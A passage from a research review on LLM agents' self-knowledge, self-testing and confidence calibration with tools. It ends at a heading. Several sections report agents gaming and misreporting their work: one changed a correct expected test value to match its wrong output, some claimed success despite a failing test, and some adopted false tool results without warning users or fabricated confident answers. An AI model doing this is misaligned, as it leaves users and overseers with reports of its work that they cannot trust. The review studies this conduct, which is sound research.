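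In the third experiment, models used tools on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and gave a new confidence estimate after each tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on repairs that would succeed, but it also rose gradually on those that would fail, which narrowed the gap between the two. Only four of the ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submission than after the first tool call. Reasoning models had no advantage.

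These results have limits. In the first two experiments, the researchers turned reasoning off because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before giving its estimate. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old.

### How a probe reads a model's activations

A model may compute information that its stated estimate leaves out, and researchers use probes to look for it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether a model registers that it needs a tool. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has tasks that require calculation, factual knowledge or following a procedure, at three levels of difficulty. One medium task, which like the hotel bug depends on remembering a leap year, asks how many days separate 25 February and 10 March 2024.

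Each model first attempted 900 training tasks without tools. A task was labelled 1, for "needs a tool", if the model failed it and 0 if the model succeeded.

Next, they gave the model each task again and recorded its activations before it wrote anything. Activations are the numbers a network computes while processing its input. Each layer produces a list of them for the last token of the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B has 29 such lists of 2,048 numbers each, or 59,392 numbers per task.

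Then they fitted a logistic regression, which turns those numbers into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ gives each one a weight, and $b$ is a constant. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ tends to be high for the tasks the model failed and low for the rest. The language model does not change. With 59,392 adjustable weights and only 900 examples, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the training set, so the researchers penalised large weights and tested the probe on 2,250 new single-step tasks.

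The probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for six open Qwen and Llama models, so it usually ranked failed tasks above solved ones.

The models' actual calls matched their need for tools much less closely. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. When the prompt described tools as expensive, most models skipped necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. Telling Qwen3-14B to reason first about whether it needed a tool reduced its calls by about 28% and its accuracy from 93.7% to 92.0%. The same instruction cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. Llama-3.1-8B said it would use a tool but then almost never wrote a valid request, so the drop is weak evidence of how well it judged when it needed help.

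Sun and colleagues also used the probe in a scaffold. Depending on the probe's reading, the scaffold began the model's reply with a sentence saying either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. On average, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Does "decodable" mean "known"?

The probe result supports the claim that a classifier can predict the model's failures from its activations, which is narrower than the title's claim that agents "already know" when to call tools. The activations also contain information about the question, and many of When2Tool's hard tasks are visibly hard, including trillion-scale arithmetic, invented historical events and made-up hash algorithms. Someone who had never used Qwen or Llama could guess that a small model would need help with these.

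Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, separate information about the question from information about the model. If a model is weak in history, a probe can predict its errors well by recognising history questions, without detecting whether the model recalls a particular date. It can also use the question's format, because guessing succeeds more often on two-option questions than on open ones.

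A second probe, trained to predict the first model's failures from another model's activations on the same questions, would separate self-knowledge from information in the question. The other model processes the same question but has no access to the first model's internal state, so if the first model's own activations predict its failures better, that is evidence of self-knowledge. The comparison has to focus on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. When both are right or both are wrong, signs of the second model's own difficulties would also predict the first model's failures.

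Sun and colleagues did not report this control, or a probe trained on the text alone. They trained a second probe to tell easy tasks from hard ones and used it to steer Qwen3-4B in the same way. At about the same number of tool calls, steering with the original probe gave 84.8% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the difficulty probe. Labels based on the model's own failures therefore seem to add some information beyond task difficulty. But both probes read the same model's activations, and the researchers acknowledge that the result does not rule out surface cues. The original probe also worked within each difficulty level, but every level mixes fifteen kinds of task, and recognising the kind of task could account for much of that success.

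Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran the other-model control on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On the full test sets, another model's activations usually predicted failures about as well as the model's own. Where the two models' results differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. One explanation is that when a model retrieves a fact, its activations carry a trace specific to that model.

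In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained whole language models as predictors and found no such advantage. Given only the question, a Qwen model and a Llama model predicted Qwen's results about equally well, and the same was true for Llama's results. Training on a record of past successes and failures did improve predictions. This complicates any comparison between a probe and a model's stated confidence, because the When2Tool probe learned from 900 labelled outcomes and the model was given none of them.

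A model's activations appear to carry some information about whether it will succeed, beyond what the question's text provides, but this information is limited. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that probes on the activations predicted success on mathematics problems better than a classifier based on the words of the question. However, the probes predicted how hard humans find a problem (correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than they predicted the model's own success rate (0.40 to 0.64). For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with the model's own success rate fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. One likely reason is that at high effort, more of the outcome depends on reasoning the model has not yet done.

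Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question is another way to rule out question difficulty as the explanation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that features of the question predicted correctness about as well as activations did across different questions, but that activations still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. This suggests that activations carry some information about how an attempt is going, which is closer to error detection than a forecast made before the model starts.

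When2Tool shows that a model's activations can be used to sort tasks by whether the model will need a tool, but not that the model has any special access to its own limits. Other experiments provide some evidence of self-knowledge in activations, though it is modest.

### Which steps can the weights support alone?

The weights can support all six steps of a check only when the check is a rereading or a calculation short enough to write out. In a larger check, they can contribute to most of the steps, but much more reliably to some than to others.

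Deciding to check needs no outside help, although the indiscriminate tool calls show that models often decide badly. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models can also choose a check unaided. The study trained probes on four models to detect whether a request calls for outside information, calculation, or a change to the outside world. The probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests. They also beat text-based classifiers by about 20 points or more on misleading requests, such as one that mentions a report called "Current Stock" but already gives the number it asks for. The models did worse than the probes when asked to classify the requests in words. The experiments did not test much finer choices, such as picking 29 February as a test date.

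A model can do only a limited amount of checking with its weights alone. Without tools, the six models in When2Tool solved an average of 69.4% of easy tasks, 54.4% of medium ones and 15.5% of hard ones. A model could trace the hotel's booking function for one stay without running it, but that would only predict what the code does.

The planted-error experiment shows that some models can notice evidence against their own work when they read results that contain it. A model's weights also enable it to revise its work, but knowing when to stop is harder. On a small set of 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 49% to 59% when researchers used the answer key to decide whether it should try again. When GPT-4 had to decide for itself, it ended at 43%.

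A model without tools can also report how confident it is. Its estimates usually rank tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, but its confidence in a patch is likely to be too high.

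## How reliably do agents catch their mistakes by running code and tests?

Models mostly lack a way to tell that their own answers are wrong, and running a program or searching the web can supply some of the missing evidence. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first systems based on this idea. After the model answers a question, it receives a prompt to identify what is wrong with the answer, with examples of how to test an answer using a search query or a program. The scaffold runs the query or program and adds the result to the conversation. The model then writes a critique and a corrected answer, and the cycle can repeat.

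Search helped ChatGPT correct its answers more than running code did. On AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions, it got 51.8% right at first and 62.0% after checking with Google, but only 55.2% when it had to write the evidence itself. It solved 72.5% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems by writing programs, and revision raised this to 78.2% with a code interpreter and 77.0% without one. One likely reason code helped less is that running a program doesn't show whether the number it produces is right.

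The prompts in that study required a check after every answer, and the researchers chose the tool for each type of task in advance. Agents now often decide for themselves when to check and which tool to use.

### Ten agents check their own solutions

Luo and colleagues ran each of ten models three times on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. Three language models read every trajectory, marked the first point where a complete solution existed, and recorded whether the agent's next checks exposed an error. The official evaluator then scored a replay of each solution as it stood at that point.

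In one task, GLM-5.2 had to finish a proof that *n* + *m* = *m* + *n* in the proof language Coq. It filled the gaps, but its solution was wrong. When it compiled the file, the compiler reported two expressions on line 13 that it could not match. GLM-5.2 traced the error to a step it had applied in the wrong direction, rewrote the step, compiled again without an error and stopped. Coq accepts only valid proofs, and a check this strict is unusual. For most tasks, the agent has to invent its own check, which may test less than the task requires.

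| Measure | Average of ten models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| First complete solutions that were correct | 31.9% | 12.0–49.2% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check exposed an error | 61.4% | 48.9–71.5% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.7% | 85.5–98.7% |
| Solutions that were correct when the check found nothing wrong | 51.5% | 29.8–67.3% |
| Exposed errors that the agent repaired | 49.4% | 23.7–75.7% |
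| Final solutions that were correct | 57.3% | 26.6–78.7% |

The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, and their later work raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points. But nearly four in ten wrong solutions passed the check, and the agents failed to fix about half of the errors it exposed.

The 61.4% may overstate how many errors the agents noticed. The judges counted an error as exposed if the output plainly contradicted a requirement, even if the agent overlooked it at first. Some repairs may therefore have failed because the agent overlooked the contradiction.

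The rates also describe only the first round of checking. Multiplying out each model's rates suggests that fixing errors exposed in that round accounts for about 19 of the 25 points. The agents seem to have fixed other errors later, after a first round that exposed nothing. The 51.5% therefore describes solutions at their first passing check, and the agents' final submissions were somewhat better.

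More capable models did not catch a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.6% of its wrong solutions, compared with 69.8% for the small Qwen3.5-9B. But Qwen's first solution was right only 12% of the time, and many of its errors were probably easy to expose, such as programs that crash. GPT-5.5 made fewer mistakes, and they were probably harder to find. A passing check from GPT-5.5 was still better evidence that a solution was correct, since 64% of the solutions that passed were correct, compared with 30% for Qwen. GPT-5.5 also repaired 75% of its exposed errors, compared with 24% for Qwen.

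The measurements contain some error. The three judges matched human labels 77% to 87% of the time on a sample of 20 trajectories. The official evaluator may also be wrong. *VerifierBench* dropped all 37 tasks it had planned to include from Terminal-Bench because their official checkers were faulty. For 35 of the tasks, the checker counted skipped tests as passes. If version 2.1 has the same fault, some of the solutions that Luo and colleagues counted as correct were wrong.

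### How much a passing check is worth

A solution that passes an agent's check is more likely to be correct than one that fails, but how likely depends on how good the agent's work was to begin with. Let $a$ be the share of solutions that are correct before the check, $c$ the share of correct solutions that pass, and $d$ the share of wrong solutions that the check flags. Then

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{ac}{ac+(1-a)(1-d)}$$

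In the ten-agent study, $c$ averaged 90.25% and $d$ averaged 61.43%. Suppose agents produce 1,000 solutions, of which 310 are correct. At those rates, about 280 of the correct solutions and about 266 of the 690 wrong ones would pass, so only 51% of the 546 passing solutions would be correct. The table compares this with the same checker applied to a batch in which 800 of the 1,000 solutions are correct.

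| Out of 1,000 solutions | 310 correct at first | 800 correct at first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions that pass | 280 | 722 |
| Wrong solutions that pass | 266 | 77 |
| Share of passes that are right | 51% | 90% |
| Wrong solutions flagged | 424 | 123 |
| Correct solutions flagged | 30 | 78 |
| Share of flags that are right | 93% | 61% |

When the same checker passes a solution in the second batch, it is right about 90% of the time, but only because that batch has fewer wrong solutions to let through. Its error reports become less reliable for the same reason.

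These figures are approximate because they treat averages over ten models as the rates of a single checker. They also count the few checks that gave no usable result as passes when the solution was wrong and as flags when it was correct. The detection rate would probably also change with the difficulty of the work. With GPT-5.5's own rates, passes in the second batch would be 88% reliable, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the average. A company that comes to trust an agent's passing tests after using it on easy jobs should not expect them to be as reliable on hard ones.

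### Where the habit of checking comes from

Luo and colleagues ran all ten models in the same scaffold, Terminus-2, which gives the model a terminal and requires an analysis, a plan and commands on each turn. Its basic prompt does not include an instruction to verify finished work, and the scaffold does not run tests automatically. Every model still checked at least 98% of its complete solutions.

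The decision to check therefore came from the weights, in the sense that these models check their work without being told to. But the study used only one scaffold, so it can't show how often the same models would check their work in another.

Models can differ greatly in how often they write tests, even within the same scaffold. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the same 500 software repairs. All six ran in mini-SWE-agent, whose prompt includes one sentence recommending tests of edge cases. GPT-5.2 wrote a new test file for 2.4% of the repairs, Gemini 3 Pro for 62.0% and MiniMax M2 for 98.6%. The prompt and tools were the same, so the models account for most of this difference.

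The habit seems to be a default set by the weights, but a few words in the scaffold's prompt can often change it. When the researchers rewrote the prompt to encourage or discourage new test files, four of the models started or stopped writing them, as requested, on 36.8% to 93.2% of the tasks.

Changing the habit made little difference. The number of repairs each model solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the repairs with almost no new test files, while MiniMax M2 solved 61.0%. Checking could still be useful, since an agent can also check its work by running the project's existing tests or trying out a line of code without saving a file.

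The contents of the test files may explain part of the result. They held more print statements than assertions, which state what a value should be. The software reports a failed assertion, but the model has to recognise for itself when a printed value is wrong.

### Why self-tests miss errors

The agents in *FeatureArc* each built 73 software features in stages, without being told whether earlier stages had worked. The agent's last self-test passed in 73.8% of the stages. The hidden tests for the new behaviour passed in 52.7% of those stages, compared with 45.2% of the stages where the last self-test failed and 50.4% of all stages. The last self-test therefore hardly helped to tell good work from bad.

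That can be consistent with the ten-agent study, in which 92.7% of reported errors were real, because the two studies looked at different checks. Luo and colleagues looked at the first check of a first solution, while *FeatureArc* recorded the last test before the agent moved on. By then, an agent has usually had a chance to fix the failures it took seriously. If it keeps working until its test passes, the last recorded result will be a pass even if the test is bad.

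Self-tests were even less informative in stages that followed a failure. When the last self-test in such a stage passed, the new work passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. The agents rarely retested earlier stages, and in 94.9% of these stages they never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

Self-tests miss some errors because the model writes the test and the code from the same misunderstanding, so testing every requirement doesn't help much if the model has misread one. *FeatureArc* identified 239 stages in which the agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion, the previous stage had not failed, and the last self-test passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 54.4% of them, the cause was wrong logic or a misread specification. In 60 such stages, the researchers examined the first expectation that the code failed to meet. The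 specifications stated it outright in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and it followed from the existing code in the other 14, so the agents had the information they needed.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* gives a fuller list of faults. Its agents wrote programs that calculate how structures and materials respond to loads. The researchers examined 249 submissions that failed the official checks and could assign more than one fault to each.

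| Fault in the agent's checking | Share of failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested only a perfect cube, and its program failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks too general to confirm the numbers | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix as evidence that its formula was right |
| Test and program share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both |
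| Test or its interpretation changed to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna's untested edit produced a negative accumulated strain |
| Pass mark too loose | 4.4% | Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

The study covered only failed submissions, so the percentages can't show how much each fault raises the risk of failure. Agents that submitted correct programs may also have tested only a cube. The labels also involve judgement. Three language models agreed completely on 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth decided the rest.

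Narrow tests can miss errors even when the agent has understood the task. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), an agent with precise specifications wrote a document service that correctly tied certain identifiers to individual users. The researchers then planted a fault that tied the identifiers to a login session instead. All the agent's tests still passed because none covered that behaviour, but an independent verifier caught the fault.

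An agent can also choose only tests that its work is bound to pass, as some agents did when they wrote verifiers for *VerifierBench*. A verifier by Qwen3.7 Plus treated an omitted optional setting as blank, although the documentation gave a default value. Every valid example that the agent tried included the setting, so the tests could not reveal the mistake. GPT-6 Astra submitted eight other faulty verifiers without having seen any of them accept a complete valid solution.

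Across 19 models, these verifiers rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1% to 70.2% of the valid ones. They were too strict, whereas the checks in the ten-agent study were too lenient. The cause may be similar, since in both settings agents test the cases they already have in mind. Those cases can miss both the bugs in an ordinary program and the valid solutions that a verifier wrongly rejects.

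Agents sometimes explain away a failing test. In *FeatureArc*, 367 stages ended on a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. Some of these explanations were probably right, since 45.2% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests. Agents can often check such an explanation by running the same test on the code from before the stage began, but they did so in only 23 of the 321 stages.

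*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found similar behaviour in 300 failed attempts by coding agents. In 184 of them, the agent claimed success after its last test run passed. In at least 43 of the 300, a test that later failed in the evaluation had already appeared in the agent's own test output, and it was failing the last time it appeared. The agents already had evidence of the error in those cases, so better tests would not have been enough.

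Good testing is also a different skill from good programming. In a separate part of the engineering study, models wrote programs and tests in a single response, without running anything. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct programs most often, 87.1% of the time, but only 49.9% of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs 54.1% of the time, and 74.3% of its tests did both. Neither model had a scaffold, so the difference lies in the weights. A buyer who picks a model for its programming score may get a weaker tester. Changing the scaffold can help, either by giving the testing to a separate critic or by stopping an agent from finishing until it has passed a check.

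### Errors that running code does not expose

Even a well-chosen calculation may not justify the conclusion a model draws from it. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call one form of this problem "tool-induced myopia", in which a model with access to code narrows its reasoning to what the code can compute and leaves out the rest of the argument.

Seven models attempted 1,000 competition mathematics problems, both with and without a code interpreter. The problems were chosen because Python would help with them but could not fully solve them. Using the interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, and o4-mini gained the most, going from 45.1% to 64.4%.

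The researchers then used GPT-5 as a judge to compare the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. With code, the models made fewer algebra and arithmetic errors, but in nearly all cases they made more logical errors, relied more on unsupported assumptions and used more invalid strategies. In one problem, a model derived the minimum of a quantity step by step without code, but with code it tried many values and reported the smallest one it found. The answer was right and the program ran correctly, but the search did not prove that no smaller value existed.

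The hotel's booking agent could make the same mistake. Suppose it tests every short stay across a month end in 2026 and 2027, finds no errors and concludes that the function works for all dates. Neither year is a leap year, so the tests miss the February fault. The program would report no error because its calculations were all correct. The agent has to notice by reasoning that it wrongly generalized from those two years to every year.

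The effect was modest on average. GPT-5 preferred the solution without code in 52.4% of comparisons, and for two of the seven models it preferred the solution with code. The gap grew with the number of times the model ran code, although problems that prompt many runs may also be harder to reason about. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The comparison shows a weakness in the models' justifications, but it covered only correct answers, so it doesn't measure how often that weakness leads to wrong ones.

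Fatahi Bayat and colleagues reduced the problem by prompting GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution by mathematical reasoning. The judge preferred the new solutions to the earlier ones with code in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, almost as low as without code.

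## How does using tools change the confidence an agent reports?

An agent has some reason to be more confident after a passing test and less confident after a crash, but the confidence it reports may change too much, too little or in the wrong direction. In one small experiment, a model became more confident in its wrong answers when it could search and less confident in them when it could run code.

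In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model. It answered questions directly, then with a prompt that let it use a tool, and then with a similar prompt after reinforcement learning on using that tool. The tool was search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. The researchers averaged the model's stated confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings. Because the questions were the same, their difficulty couldn't explain a difference in confidence between settings.

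| Questions and tool | Measure | Direct answer | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | Accuracy | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% |
| | Confidence when wrong | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| | Rough calibration gap | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| AIME 2024, code | Accuracy | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% |
| | Confidence when wrong | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| | Rough calibration gap | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
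| MATH-500, code | Accuracy | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% |
| | Confidence when wrong | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| | Rough calibration gap | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

The "confidence when wrong" rows show that confidence in wrong answers rose with trained search and fell with trained code use, the pattern that gave the paper its title. The same happened on the other two test sets, where it rose from 0.859 to 0.967 with trained search on HotpotQA and fell from 0.968 to 0.879 with trained code use on AIME 2025.

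Confidence on wrong answers is only part of calibration. The "rough calibration gap" rows subtract accuracy from confidence when wrong, which assumes the model is equally confident on all questions. This assumption is crude, but for the trained agents it gives figures close to the calibration errors that Xuan and colleagues measured directly (0.53, 0.69 and 0.15). By this estimate, search brought the model's confidence on Natural Questions closer to its success rate, because accuracy nearly tripled while confidence rose only a little. On HotpotQA the gap hardly changed. Prompted code use widened the gap on both mathematics sets because the model got many more problems wrong, even though it became less sure of its wrong answers.

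The pilot study shows how confident this model is when it is wrong, which matters to someone who has to act on the answer, but it doesn't show that search harms calibration overall or that code always improves it. It also can't show whether confidence in right answers changed by the same amount. If it did, the model would be no worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The trained agents were poor at that anyway. The search agent's AUROC on Natural Questions was 0.60, and the code agent's on AIME 2024 was 0.49, which is about chance, though that competition has only 30 problems. These results all come from one small model. Xuan and colleagues later trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to report better confidence, but they did not repeat the three-way comparison on a large one.

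### Why search and code might differ

Xuan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the feedback each tool gives. An interpreter reports syntax errors and crashes, so the model sometimes gets a sign that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, and the model treats having searched and found results as support for its answer. They also attribute the pattern to noise in the search results.

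The researchers' own data count against their claim about noise. Their trained agent normally searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When they connected it to Serper, a commercial web search service they describe as noisier, its accuracy on a set of short factual questions rose from 34.8% to 76.2% and its calibration error fell from 0.61 to 0.21. Adding each error to the matching accuracy suggests that the agent's average confidence was about 96% with Wikipedia and 98% with the web. It seems to have been almost certain either way, and its calibration improved because the web contained more of the answers.

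The experiment used search only on the factual questions and code only on the mathematics, so the difference could also come from the kind of question. When the model was prompted to use code, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.2% to 4.4%, which suggests that it struggled to use the interpreter at all. A run full of error messages might well lower its confidence, but because of poor programming rather than careful checking.

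Incomplete evidence might matter more than noisy evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes Lathkar's finding that, on questions that require several facts, confirming one intermediate fact can increase confident wrong answers before the complete evidence reduces them. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. A search confirms who the director was, and the model guesses the birthplace more confidently than it would have otherwise. HotpotQA consists of questions like this, and confidence in wrong answers rose more there than on Natural Questions.

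Some of the change may come from reasoning rather than from the tools, because a run with tools usually involves more reasoning than a direct answer. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after they solved a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became substantially less calibrated on logic problems after working through them, but in a sample of 200 wrong answers from several models, confidence generally fell after the work. Reasoning alone could therefore have moved Qwen's confidence in either direction.

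The explanation about error messages is the easiest of these to test, because a researcher can break a tool on purpose and control whether it returns an error.

### Trust in faulty tool output

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested how six models responded to tool faults in 1,920 trials. The agents recognized a problem 91.3% of the time when a tool reported an error, but only 58.8% of the time when it returned a wrong value in the correct format. They also reported a problem 26.8% of the time when there was none, so silent faults raised the rate by 32 percentage points and announced faults by about 65. Prompting the agents to check after every call did not eliminate the difference. This supports the idea that explicit errors make agents doubt, and suggests that silent failures will rarely produce as much doubt.

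Researchers noticed that models trust faulty tools before agents were in wide use. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, simple arithmetic problems along with a calculator's output. When the output had a wrong digit, the wrong sign or the wrong number of digits, models often copied it and invented reasoning to justify it, and accuracy fell as much as 47% below the best result without a calculator. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 23% to 53%. When GPT-3.5 only had to accept or reject the output, it was right 79% of the time without any warning, so it could often recognize wrong results that it would otherwise have used.

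Newer models still do this. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with web search, a code interpreter and a second model that summarised documents. They altered what each tool returned. For example, an agent asked who the German chancellor was might read search results that named Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor. The agents included plausible errors like this in their final answers 68.0% of the time with search, 40.1% with the summariser and 35.5% with code.

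Trusting a search over memory is usually sensible, so the questions that the model could already answer correctly without the tool are more informative. On those, the false result replaced the right answer 56.4% of the time with search and 33.5% with code. In a smaller search test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) abandoned their answers on 33% to 40% of the questions they had got right unaided.

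These results complicate the contrast between vague search results and firm feedback from code, because a code interpreter's output looks definite even when it is wrong. The GPT models in the main test solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without a tool, then accepted a false output on 49% to 60% of the ones they could solve. The set-up is artificial, since real interpreters almost never get arithmetic wrong. But they also return definite-looking wrong answers when the program they run contains a mistake.

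The way the scaffold presents a result also matters. When Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false code outputs in the user's message instead of as a tool's return, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The conditions also differed in other ways, including whether the model had tools at all, so the change in presentation may not explain the whole drop. Adoption of false search results did not fall (75.4% as a tool's return and 77.4% in the user's message). Testing a model by pasting code output into a question could therefore badly underestimate how readily it adopts an interpreter's output.

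An agent can apparently detect an error in a tool's output, at least in its reasoning, and still report the result without a warning. Two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% to 96% of the runs in which they adopted a false code output, and in 64% to 73% they wrote down the correct value. Yet across search and code, only 4.2% of final answers that contained the false content warned the user. One model, Muse, gave most of those warnings, and without it the share was 1.5%. Yang and colleagues did not ask the agents for a numerical confidence, but a warning is the nearest equivalent in an ordinary reply.

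*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) traces confident fabrication to the moment when the agent first receives faulty data and accepts it without noticing a problem. In 6% to 26% of the paper's runs with broken tools, the agent gave a specific, confident final answer that it had never obtained. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compared correct feedback, misleading feedback and no task evidence within the same loop. Agents that benefited from a working tool could do worse with a misleading tool than with no task evidence.

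In the hotel example, the equivalent fault would be a test runner that skips the leap-year test and still prints "all tests passed". An agent that became more confident after reading this would be responding sensibly to a faulty tool. Better calibration in the weights might make the agent a little more cautious about passing tests in general, but it would have to check which tests had run to learn that this one was skipped.

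### Frontier models with tools on and off

The best 2026 comparison of stated probabilities with and without a tool is *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026), a forecasting study. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, predicted the outcomes of 150 questions traded on the prediction market Kalshi. Each model forecast every question at five points in the market's life, with and without web search. Searches returned only material from before the forecast date, and the models did not receive the market price.

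The researchers compared each model's Brier score with that of the market price at the same moment:

$$\text{Brier skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}_{\text{model}}}{\text{Brier}_{\text{market}}}$$

A model that matched the market would score 0. Search improved all ten models' overall scores by 0.14 to 0.59. Every model gained a lot from search on the day before a market closed, when the outcome was probably close to public knowledge. These gains are hard to reconcile with a general rule that search makes models overconfident, because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily.

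However, search lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date, and it made 7 of the 10 models worse on political questions. GPT-5.2, for example, scored −0.005 without search, almost level with the market, and −0.484 with search. Without a breakdown of the Brier score, we can't tell whether the model became overconfident or followed misleading evidence to the wrong side. Lee and colleagues also gave no confidence intervals for these results, and each category had only 30 markets.

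A forecast differs from an agent's confidence in its own work because the probability is itself the answer. For ordinary questions, developers often publish accuracy with and without tools. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, correctly answered 56.8% of Humanity's Last Exam by reasoning alone and 64.7% with search and code execution, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page summarising the model's results on that benchmark. Its average confidence would have had to rise by about eight points to match that gain, and accuracy figures can't show whether it did.

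Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave agents tools in every condition and varied how hard the evidence was to find. Six agents, running models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, used Python and file-search tools to answer 41 questions about invented financial documents. The folder held only the relevant documents in one condition and many more in the other. With the larger folder, the agents made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls, and their accuracy fell by 4 to 18 points. According to Sánchez, a model in this setting states the same confidence whether it is right or wrong.

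More tool calls alone therefore don't justify more confidence, since agents also search longer when they are struggling. The study has clear weaknesses. It has one author, who works for a company, and an audit found that several conclusions depended on how the automatic grader scored the answers. Frontier models also aren't always overconfident. On a separate quiz about reading charts, Fable 5 answered 97.1% of questions correctly, with an average confidence of 89.3%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 84.3% correctly, with an average confidence of 97.8%.

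### Estimates before, during and after a repair

An agent's confidence can change over the many steps of a software repair. Kaddour and colleagues tracked it on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real repairs that change an average of 107 lines across about four files. One agent did the repair, and a separate agent running the same model, called the assessor here, estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. The assessor saw the task and the code for the first estimate, the trajectory so far for estimates during the work, and the finished patch at the end.

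| Mean estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

After the work, all three models overestimated their success by more than 30 points. They were also no better at telling failures from successes after seeing the patch. The AUROC was slightly higher before the work than after it for every model (0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude), but these differences are well within the margin of error. There were only 100 tasks, of which Gemini solved 22, and the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC after the work ran from 0.46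 to 0.70. Still, reading the finished patch ought to have clearly improved the models' assessments, and it didn't for any of them. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the assessor from how hard the task is.

Kaddour and colleagues blocked the assessors from running code to keep them from seeing test results ahead of time. The assessors could only read files, search the code and inspect its history, though those watching a run in progress could also read the output the coding agent had already produced. The study therefore measures confidence after reading and searching, and what the same models would report after running a test, good or bad, remains unknown from it. A passing self-test might raise confidence further, but in the ten-agent study by Luo and colleagues, only about half of the solutions that passed the agent's first check were correct.

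#### Doubt that does not track failure

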